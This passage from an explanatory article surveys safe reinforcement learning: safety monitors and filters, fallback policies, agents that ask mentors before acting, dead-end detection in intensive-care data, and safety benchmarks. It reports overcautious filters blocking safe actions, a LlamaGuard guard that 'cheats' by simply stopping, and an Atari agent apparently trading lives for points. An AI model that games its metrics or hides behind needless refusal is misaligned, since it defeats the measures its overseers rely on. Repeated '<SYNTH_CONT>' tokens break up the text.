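| Real robot, balls | 13.5% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 30.5% |

Neither measure counts false alarms, so a monitor that raised the alarm at every step would score perfectly on both. The average squared error of the estimates would reveal such a monitor. This error fell from 1.04 to 0.09 on simulated flat ground, but only from 0.18 to 0.13 in the simulated ball test.

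On the real robot, the estimate still missed between a fifth and a third of the dangerous states. For pushes, looking ahead an average of two steps worked slightly better than looking ahead 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensors made events many steps ahead hard to predict, whereas the balls followed smooth paths and a motion-capture system tracked them.

These values also describe the robot's existing policy. A negative estimate means that the robot will probably fall under that policy, though it might stay upright under a better one. To prevent the fall, an engineer needs an alternative policy and a rule for switching to it.

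### Safety filters

A safety filter has three parts: a monitor that predicts whether a proposed action would take the system out of the safe set, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when the fallback replaces the agent's choice. For the car, the monitor checks whether d − v²/10 will still be at least zero after the next step, and the fallback is full braking. For the pump, the filter changes "fast" to "slow" whenever the pump is intact. ReGuard, the guardrail for language models described earlier, has the same structure.

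The simplest rule lets every safe action through unchanged and replaces only the unsafe ones. This minimizes interference, but in a car, for example, the driver may feel nothing until the car brakes as hard as it can. Filters based on control barrier functions instead slow the system down gradually as it approaches the edge of a known safe set.

A value-based monitor looks up the estimated safety value, which is fast but only as reliable as the estimate. A rollout-based monitor instead simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and approves the action if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

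This check differs from the runtime-assurance rule criticised by Miller and colleagues, which simulates the untrusted controller and can therefore detect danger too late for the backup to prevent it. Each approved action comes with a tested plan for stopping afterwards, which the filter follows if the agent's next proposal fails the check. The fallback can be an unverified neural network because the simulation checks the particular manoeuvre it would perform, but the simulator must be accurate.

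### What a perfect filter costs

A filter can make an agent worse at its task if the agent doesn't know about it, because the agent may keep proposing an unsafe action and being overruled. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the agent can avoid this loss, which engineers often assume is inevitable, by training behind the same filter that it will later use.

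They start from the strictest form of the problem, in which the agent maximises its return but its probability of ever failing has to be zero. A perfect filter φ(s, a) meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

- Its output is always a safe action, meaning one after which every possible next state is in the safe set.
- If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

They then treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action a in state s, but the filtered action φ(s, a) determines both the transition and the reward. The theorem has three parts. The agent never leaves the safe set, even at the start of training when its choices are random. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered environment. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then running that policy with the filter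 gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still follow the best safe policy and earn its usual return. The filter turns any other policy into safe behaviour, which can't earn more than the best safe policy. The two maximum returns are therefore equal.

"No loss" means no loss relative to the best safe policy. With γ = 0.9 and a ten-step delay, the return is 13.0 for running the pump fast and 10 for running it slowly. The filter reduces the controller's return to 10, and the theorem guarantees only that no other safe controller could do better.

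The pump example also shows why the filter has to stay on after training. "Fast" and "slow" have the same effect while the filter is on, so training gives the controller no reason to prefer either. A controller that has learned to choose "fast" every time is optimal with the filter on, but it will break the pump as soon as someone removes the filter.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it.
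- The transitions and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists.

The result also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't establish how quickly an agent learns. Standard algorithms that use neural networks often have no proof that they converge at all.

### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A three-wheeled car either drove to a goal among four pillars or circled quickly inside a square wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation. The car's observations have more than 40 dimensions, too many to calculate the safety value exactly, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to learn both the safety value and the fallback policy.

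They compared a value-based filter and a rollout-based filter with CPO and with an ordinary agent whose episode ended at the first violation. They trained each method five times on each task, for 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task over a total of 1.25 million training steps. The value-based filter allowed some because its estimates contained errors, but fewer than either method without a filter. CPO had the most violations in the goal task, and the ordinary agent had the most in the circle task.

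Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of the other methods. In the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned significantly more than the rest, even after CPO had trained for longer. The theorem can't explain why a filtered agent would outperform an unfiltered agent, which could take all the same actions. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped the car learn because it spent its training time on safe, useful laps instead of crashes.

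The conditions favoured the rollout-based filter. Its simulator predicted the car's movement exactly, which no simulator does for a real car. A stopped car is also always safe in these tasks, whereas an aircraft has no such safe state.

### Noise without limits

The theorem has a problem when noise is modelled with a normal distribution, which is very common. Suppose a random error shifts the car's position at each step, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A shift of a metre has a probability below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, but not zero. The probability of a shift large enough to bring the car into contact with the pedestrian is also above zero, however far apart they are.

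In the theorem, an action is safe only if every possible next state is in the safe set. With this noise, no action in any state is safe, so the safe set is empty. The theorem requires a nonempty safe set, so it does not apply to the car. The same problem arose with brakes that occasionally fail.

Engineers usually respond by assuming that disturbances stay within fixed bounds, and Oh and colleagues have such systems in mind. The guarantee then holds only while the assumption does. If the designers of the car assume shifts of at most 5 centimetres, the probability of a larger shift is about 0.00000057 at each step. Over a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps per second, the chance of at least one larger shift is 44 per cent. Such a shift will rarely cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers what happens afterwards. Wider bounds are less likely to be exceeded, but they shrink the safe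 set and make the filter more cautious.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. If an action leads to a margin of 4 with probability 0.99 and a margin of −1 with probability 0.01, the average is 3.95, which looks very safe. Ganai and colleagues warn that a safety value calculated this way is not useful for hard limits. They describe an alternative that estimates ν*, the lowest achievable probability of failure:

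ν*(s) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise minₐ E[ ν*(s′) ]

A filter could block actions after which ν* exceeds some small limit, but the small risks it lets through could still add up.

### Learned and overcautious filters

A filter that overestimates the safe set lets dangerous actions through, as the value-based filter did. Underestimating the set keeps the agent safe but also blocks safe actions, and in the extreme case the filter has a perfect safety record because it never lets the car move. For example, if the filter assumes braking at 4 m/s² when the brakes can manage 5, a car travelling at 20 m/s has to stay 50 metres from a pedestrian when 40 would be enough.

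The argument behind the theorem still works for a filter that is valid but too cautious, but the result is weaker. An agent that trains behind such a filter can reach the best return among the policies the filter allows. This may fall short of the best safe policy's return, by an amount that depends on which safe actions the filter blocks.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) measures this loss and presents a way to reduce it. The method starts with a small set of states around an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever. It then trains a fallback policy to return to that set quickly. The policy's value is βᴺ if it arrives safely in N steps, where β is a discount factor, and 0 if it fails on the way or never arrives.

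The enlarged safe set contains every state from which the fallback can return safely within a fixed time. Before each action, the program simulates the fallback from the current state, so it never has to map the whole set. It then calculates how the proposed action would change the outcome. If the action would endanger the return, the program substitutes the nearest action that wouldn't. This correction is part of the network during training, so the agent learns how its proposed actions will be changed.

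In the harder of the two tasks, a simulated drone has to follow a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres, but the drone must not rise above 3 metres. The drone's state has ten dimensions. The researchers trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per training run.

| Method | Safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| New method, learned fallback | 100% | 0.59 m |
| New method, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 1.34 m |
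| Barrier function filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

The two versions of the new method differ only in their fallback policy, so the gap between 0.59 and 1.34 metres shows how much a needlessly small safe set hurts performance. Near the ceiling, the learned fallback could rescue the drone from 69 per cent of the tested states, compared with 36 per cent for the hand-designed one. In a simpler task, keeping a vehicle in its lane, the learned safe set with a longer recovery time covered 98 per cent of the largest possible safe set on the slice examined.

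The high penalty did surprisingly well. It kept 99.9 per cent of episodes safe, its worst violation was 4 millimetres, and it followed the loop more closely than the new method did when the new method used a hand-designed fallback. But it came with no guarantee, and nobody could have known beforehand that this penalty would be large enough.

Yun and colleagues also tested how the drone performs when it has the filter only during training or only afterwards. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41 to 45 per cent worse. Removing it after training reduced the share of safe episodes from 100 per cent to zero, because the agent had learned to rely on the filter completely, like the controller that always chooses "fast".

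The calculation took 0.62 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a real drone. But the proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and that the drone starts inside the enlarged safe set. It guarantees safety only within the model, so a gust of wind that the model leaves out could still push the drone through the ceiling.

### One value for the task and for safety

A filter needs a fallback policy before the agent starts learning its task, and it can make the agent's movements jerky at the edge of the safe set. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, instead combine task and safety in a single value. Leaving out the disturbances that their version also includes, their equation is

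Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r(s, a), g(s) } + γ · min{ r(s, a) + E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ], S(s, a) }

Here S(s, a) is the discounted safety value, from the equation of Fisac and colleagues, if the agent takes action a and then follows its current policy. Q cannot exceed S, however large the task reward, so Q is low or negative whenever S is, as happens when the agent is heading for a failure. If the agent is safe and S is high, neither minimum has any effect, and the equation reduces to the ordinary one.

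Q determines the policy, the policy determines S, and S limits Q. A tiny change in Q can switch the agent to a different action and make S jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update S faster than Q, so that S tracks the changing policy. They prove that if learning gets close enough to a safe policy, it stays safe and converges to the best safe return.

The ceiling must not get in the way of safe behaviour, so they multiply all safety margins by a factor K. They show that this is large enough:

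K ≥ (2 − γ) · R_max / ((1 − γ) · δ)

R_max is the largest reward, and δ is the lowest safety value that a safe policy can have before scaling. For the pump with γ = 0.99, K must be at least 202. With K = 202 and a ten-step delay, running slowly scores 100 and running fast scores −164, so the controller keeps the pump intact. If some safe policies come arbitrarily close to failure, δ is zero and no finite K is enough.

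Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on eleven simulated robot tasks, with a second network trained to push the robot into failure. Each result is an average over 1,500 test runs. The highest average cost in any task was 0.03, and in seven of the tasks it was zero to two decimal places. A safety filter also had zero cost in seven tasks, but its cost reached 0.35 in another.

The new method also earned more reward than the filter in ten of the eleven tasks, often by a wide margin. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, it earned 3,267, compared with the filter's 1,170. This doesn't contradict the theorem on perfect filters, because this filter allowed violations in four tasks.

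Whether a "near-zero" average is acceptable depends on the stakes. If each failure counts as 1, an average of 0.03 means three failures in every hundred runs, which may be acceptable for a hopping robot in a simulator but would not be for a car. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their proof no longer holds when neural networks estimate the values. The method also offers no protection until the agent has learned what is unsafe, whereas a valid filter works from the first step.

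Long delays cause another problem because S is discounted. The proof assumes that S is clearly negative for every action that leaves the safe set. For the pump with γ = 0.99, this assumption fails once the breakdown is 69 or more steps away. With K = 202, the equation still favours running slowly for delays of up to 138 steps, but it favours running fast for longer delays. For a delay of 1,000 steps, K would have to be about 2.3 million, the same size as the single penalty the pump needed before. Rao and colleagues report that a large K can make training unstable, and advise setting it as high as is practical.

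## Learning about disasters that must never be tried

A safety filter can protect an agent from its first step onward only if someone already knows, or can calculate, which actions are safe. Without that knowledge, an agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is fatal by taking it. That is acceptable in a simulator, where the next episode starts over, but not in a hospital. A predictive model doesn't remove the problem. SMBPO could practise avoiding falls in simulated runs, but its networks had learned what leads to a fall by training on episodes in which the robot fell.

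Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. Suppose the pump's controller picks a speed at random on 1 per cent of steps and otherwise runs the pump slowly. It then has a 0.5 per cent chance per step of starting the fatal countdown, and a 99.3 per cent chance of starting it within 1,000 steps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that learners with this kind of exploration eventually enter every trap they meet. But an agent that explores less may never learn the best policy. According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), an agent can be sure of eventually learning the best policy in any environment only if it tries every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

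### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the pump's two buttons have no labels, so the controller doesn't know which one runs the pump fast. It presses the left button first with probability p. It therefore dooms the pump with probability p if the left button is the fast one, and with probability 1 − p if the right button is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. A better algorithm can't help, because nothing the controller observes before the first press shows which button is the fast one.

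*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one unknown action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent risks Hell if it tries an unknown action and may miss Heaven if it doesn't.

Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, which is often the best one. A learner succeeds if its average regret per step approaches zero. An agent trapped in Hell loses the same amount at every step, so its average regret can't approach zero. Kosoy proves, using two environments with the actions swapped, that every algorithm fails this test in at least one of them.

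Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, or that someone resets the environment after each episode. Another approach judges the agent only against the best it could still have done from the states it reached. By that standard, an agent that has caused an irreversible catastrophe performs perfectly if all its remaining actions are equally bad.

If some errors are permanent, the agent needs a source of information other than trial and error. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, somebody has the necessary knowledge. But that knowledge is often too complex or intuitive to write as a formal rule, so it may be easier to let the agent ask someone who has it.

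### Survival as a product

An agent that asks for help can still make mistakes when it acts alone, and even rare mistakes add up over a long run. If an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

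The usual standard requires a learner's average regret per step to approach zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, which would count as a success by that standard. But if each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the learner has a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero, which is much more demanding.

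### Acting when the situation is familiar

Their agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The algorithm works as follows:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action, based on how well various candidate policies have matched the mentor's answers so far.
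2. The program searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is within a set distance ε of the current one, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer.

The agent also asks the mentor at random moments, to correct the learning method. In step 2, the action must be familiar as well as the situation. For example, a controller that has seen the mentor run similar pumps slowly thousands of times must still ask before it runs one fast.

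The method relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance x from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step is lower than the mentor's by at most L times x, where L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance measure must treat the two spots as very different for the assumption to hold.

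A wrong action that passes step 3 therefore adds a risk of at most Lε. The total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but leads to more questions.

The 2025 paper gives a version of the algorithm whose bounds are easy to calculate in a simple case. In this case, a single number describes each situation, L is 1, and the learning method would make at most one mistake if the mentor corrected it after every step. The agent asks the mentor on only a small, random share of steps, so it may repeat that mistake many times before it asks and the mentor corrects it.

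| Planned steps | ε | Expected mistakes, at most | Added risk over the whole run, at most | Steps with a random question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 32 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 316 | 0.32% | 0.32% |

Regret and the rate of queries vanish in the sense that both shrink as the planned run gets longer, although the number of queries still rises, from about 32,000 to 32 million in the table. But each further step during a run can only add to the risk. Designers choose ε in advance, and a longer run requires a smaller ε.

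When n numbers describe each situation, the bounds shrink only in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps. If n is 10, the agent has to ask at random on 53 per cent of the steps in a million-step run. Reducing this to 1 per cent would take 10⁴⁴ steps.

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so a mentor who survives 37 per cent of the time gives the agent no useful protection. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it. Like the overseer in MONA, the mentor has to foresee delayed disasters.

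### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent can't always avoid catastrophe by asking its mentor only a few questions, even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor. In the worst case, if the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches 0, its probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

The proof divides the range of possible situations into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so knowing the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in another.

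Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks at most 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, where the agent chooses wrongly about half the time. Each wrong choice has an average risk of only 0.000025, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of surviving all million steps is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

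This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the algorithm assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, while the proof uses mentors whose policies become more complicated as the run gets longer. A simple policy class isn't enough for the guarantee without local generalization.

### Earning reward without a second chance

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful, so Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward in an environment without resets. They measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret keeps growing for the rest of the run.

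They prove that the same algorithm works here. The agent's expected loss of reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on its total added risk. Roughly, if the agent has a 1 per cent chance of straying from the mentor's path, it loses at most about 1 per cent of the available reward on average. The average loss per step approaches zero as the added risk does.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes too much computation, and it requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which is still a major open problem. They suggest that giving the agent a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

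An agent can also do better than its mentor. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how an advisor would act in it. The agent takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible, and otherwise lets the advisor act. With the unlabelled pump, the hypotheses differ on which button the advisor would press, so the agent delegates once, watches the advisor press the slow button and then presses it too.

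The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent's average performance then approaches the best possible in the long run, even if the advisor usually does much worse. But the true environment has to be on the agent's list, and the proof covers only a finite number of states.

Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent cautious by changing the rewards it considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L. Suppose L is 99 and the agent has learned to expect an average reward of 0.9. If it believes a new plan has a 1 per cent chance of leading to −99 forever, the plan's expected average reward is at most 0, even if it otherwise earns the maximum, so the agent stays with what it knows.

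A mentor takes over whenever the best plan's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. *Golden Handcuffs* proves that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. It also proves that the agent's own plans never cause a kind of event that no mentor has caused before, provided a short computer program can recognise that kind of event. The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. No computer could run this idealised agent exactly, but *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates when an approximation would make the same decision to defer.

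*When to Ask for Help*, by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, describes a more practical method for robots that get stuck. The method trains simulated robots to avoid irreversible states, such as one where an object has fallen off the table, and to request a reset when they predict they are in one. A person then labels some of the states the robot visited as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one by repeatedly checking the midpoint of the remaining stretch. For a run of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten labels instead of 1,000.

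On difficult object-handling tasks, the robots needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. But Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the robots inevitably enter irreversible states while exploring. Learning this way is fine when a person can put the object back, but it doesn't help with disasters that nobody can undo.

### Declining to act without a mentor

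A mentor may not always be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining is always safe and earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation, and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

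An agent that tries the policy before checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very far from the familiar one, the agent can't learn whether the policy always earns 1 or is disastrous without trying it. This is Heaven or Hell again, except that the agent can safely decline to choose, in which case it gives up whatever the policy might have earned.

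Their algorithm never tries the policy outside a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small cells and keeps using the policy in each cell until the results show that it does harm there. The region's radius grows with the natural logarithm of the planned number of steps. For a million steps, the radius is 13.8, so if L is 1, a single attempt loses at most about 14, apart from random noise. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero as the run gets longer.

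The agent thus learns from errors that are bad but recoverable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. A dead patient or a broken pump doesn't fit this model. The approach also requires abstaining to be safe, which isn't true for a car travelling at speed.

### Learning from patients who died

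An agent can also learn from others' past failures. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 had died. Because hospitals can't experiment freely on patients, the records contain too little variety to identify the best treatment reliably, so the researchers looked for treatments to avoid instead.

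They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, doctors chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised the patient's history as a state, and two others estimated separate value functions:

- Q_D comes from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. Its negative, −Q_D(s, a), is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a.
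- Q_R comes from a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. It is the highest achievable probability of recovery.

Neither function uses discounting, so a distant death counts as much as an imminent one. One function would be enough to identify a dead end if its estimates were perfect, but they aren't, so Fatemi and colleagues use the second to check the first.

They then limit how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

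π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The probability that the policy chooses a treatment can't exceed the best remaining chance of a good outcome after that treatment. If a treatment leads to death or a dead end with a probability of at least 80 per cent, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. A treatment that is certain to lead to death is ruled out.

The rule lets a policy choose a treatment with a 10 per cent risk of death up to 90 per cent of the time, even if a completely safe alternative exists. In a dead end, every treatment has a limit of zero, so no policy can obey the rule. The rule works best for excluding the worst options before a doctor chooses among the rest.

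Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on data from 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, none of which they had used for training. The program raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death was above about 25 per cent and the estimated chance of recovery was below about 75 per cent. They report that 12 per cent of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The false positive rate at 24 hours was 0.6 per cent.

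Because most patients survive, even this low rate produces many false alarms. If the rates applied to everyone in the test, the program would flag about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived. Longer-lasting flags were more informative. About a third of patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors.

The researchers could follow the records of 151 patients from 24 hours before the first flag to 16 hours after it. Survivors and non-survivors looked similar before the flag and diverged after it. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, and doctors had often chosen treatments that the program rated well below the best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the deterioration was preventable.

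*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by using the average of the worst outcomes, as in CVaR, to decide when to raise a flag. Its study covers 6,188 patients from a newer version of the database.

### What hospital records can't show

The 12 per cent figure is a model's estimate. Nobody tested whether those patients would have lived longer with a different treatment, and a patient's death after a flag doesn't prove that the treatment caused it.

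Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 5 to 4 per cent in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe cases and 10 of 100 mild ones. About 36 of the 100 patients who receive the drug die, compared with about 10 of the 100 who don't. The drug helps both groups but appears to almost quadruple the death rate.

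A program can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was. The sepsis records contained 44 measurements for each patient, but doctors may also respond to signs that weren't recorded. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that reinforcement learning was biased against aggressive treatment for this reason, and they developed a method to reduce the bias. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) also warns that existing methods may recommend treatment that isn't intensive enough. A program that learned from such records to avoid disasters could therefore cause them by undertreating patients.

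Records also make it hard to show that a state is a dead end, because they contain only the treatments doctors tried. An untried treatment might have saved a patient whom no recorded treatment could. The study's definition of death makes this harder because it includes cases in which the patient asked to stop treatment or doctors disconnected life support. If doctors usually withdraw care in a certain state, that state will look hopeless in the data whether or not it is.

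Fatemi and colleagues didn't test their method at another hospital or ask doctors to review the treatments it flagged. They warn that nobody should use it by itself to deny a patient treatment.

### Why neural networks forget disasters

An agent that has learned about a disaster can forget it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate Q. A DQN usually trains on a store of its recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops producing new examples of it, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. Further training on ordinary states can then change the network's estimates for the dangerous ones, until the agent returns to them.

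A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears from the store along with the disaster. Keeping all past experience doesn't either, because disasters make up an ever smaller share of the examples. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state avoids this problem, since updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, but tables are impractical for large problems.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to move right when the player is below a certain height and left when it is above. A DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it started moving right at every height and fell off again.

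Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program adds the states within that radius to a danger store, which it never deletes from, and adds earlier states to a safe store. Every update of the fear model draws half its examples from each store, so dangerous states remain half of its training data however rare catastrophes become.

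The program then subtracts fear from the value that the DQN learns to predict:

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. The loss can be larger in tasks where the best policy stays close to danger, because ε is higher. Their example is a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave.

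The fear radius has to reach back to states where the agent can still avoid the catastrophe. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a small radius kept failing because their fear models reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better. For the pump with a ten-step delay, a radius of nine marks exactly the countdown states, while a radius of 20 also marks the intact pump as dangerous.

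In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. Training the DQN more often on catastrophes, without a danger zone around them, did not help. The fear model also raised the score in three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had found a way to trade lives for points.

The fear model learns from the agent's own catastrophes, so it alone can't teach an agent about a disaster that must never happen. But it could help an agent remember disasters that others have recorded. Fatemi and colleagues used a similar safeguard for the rare deaths in their data. They drew two of the 64 examples in every training batch from a separate store that held only the final steps of patients who had died.

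## Testing whether an agent avoids distant catastrophe

Whatever method designers use to keep an agent away from disaster, they need evidence that it works, and no single number provides it. Suppose the pump breaks after ten fast steps, γ is 0.9, and the controller can also leave the pump off, which earns nothing. Four controllers then compare as follows:

| Controller | Return | Pumps broken in training | Pumps broken in use |
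|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs fast | 13.0 | all | all |
| Runs slowly, after learning from breakdowns | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Runs slowly, after training behind a safety filter | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Never starts the pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller that breaks every pump has the highest return. The other three break none after training, and counting breakages during training as well still gives the idle controller the same score as the useful one with the filter. Task success also misleads if nobody checks how the agent succeeded. If the task is to earn 15 in ten steps, only the controller that breaks the pump completes it.

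### The price of safety

The return an agent must give up to be safe is the difference in return between the best policy and the best safe policy. In this example it is 13.0 − 10 = 3.0. The idle controller gives up 13.0, which is 10 more than safety requires.

An agent can also sometimes stay safe without giving up any return. At γ = 0.99, running slowly earns the highest return anyway, so a controller that ignores safety passes the test. A task can show whether an agent will give up reward to stay safe only if staying safe lowers its return. If the breakdown takes 1,000 steps to occur instead of ten, staying safe at γ = 0.99 lowers the return by 100, half of the best return.

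Outside small examples, nobody knows the best policies, so researchers compare trained agents with each other. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, in which simulated robots earn reward and incur costs. In one task, a robot drives from goal to goal through an arena full of hazards. In the episode the paper illustrates, an agent trained with PPO, an ordinary algorithm that ignores costs, drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained to limit its costs went around most hazards and reached 31 goals.

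That suggests that safety lowers reward by about 6 per cent, but such a comparison also depends on how well each agent has learned. In a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one ordinary training setting raised the reward of three safe methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Before that change, a reader could easily have blamed safety for a loss of reward that poor tuning had caused.

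How much reward an agent gives up for safety also depends on how strict the limit is. Tomilin and colleagues trained one method with cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. An agent that gives up little reward under a loose budget may therefore have to give up much more to be almost perfectly safe.

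Final scores can miss safety violations that happened earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four safe methods throughout training on a task where a humanoid robot has to walk below a speed limit. All four ended within the safety budget, but three had exceeded it earlier, one by more than the whole budget on average. Such violations hardly matter in a simulator, but a real robot would have done damage before training ended.

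### Agents that stop or cannot act

An agent that stops at the first sign of danger causes no failures. In Pandya and colleagues' driving experiment, LlamaGuard without a fallback had the lowest failure rate for this reason, but it succeeded no more often than the unguarded language models. Pandya and colleagues say it "cheats", because a real car can't simply leave the road at the moment of danger.

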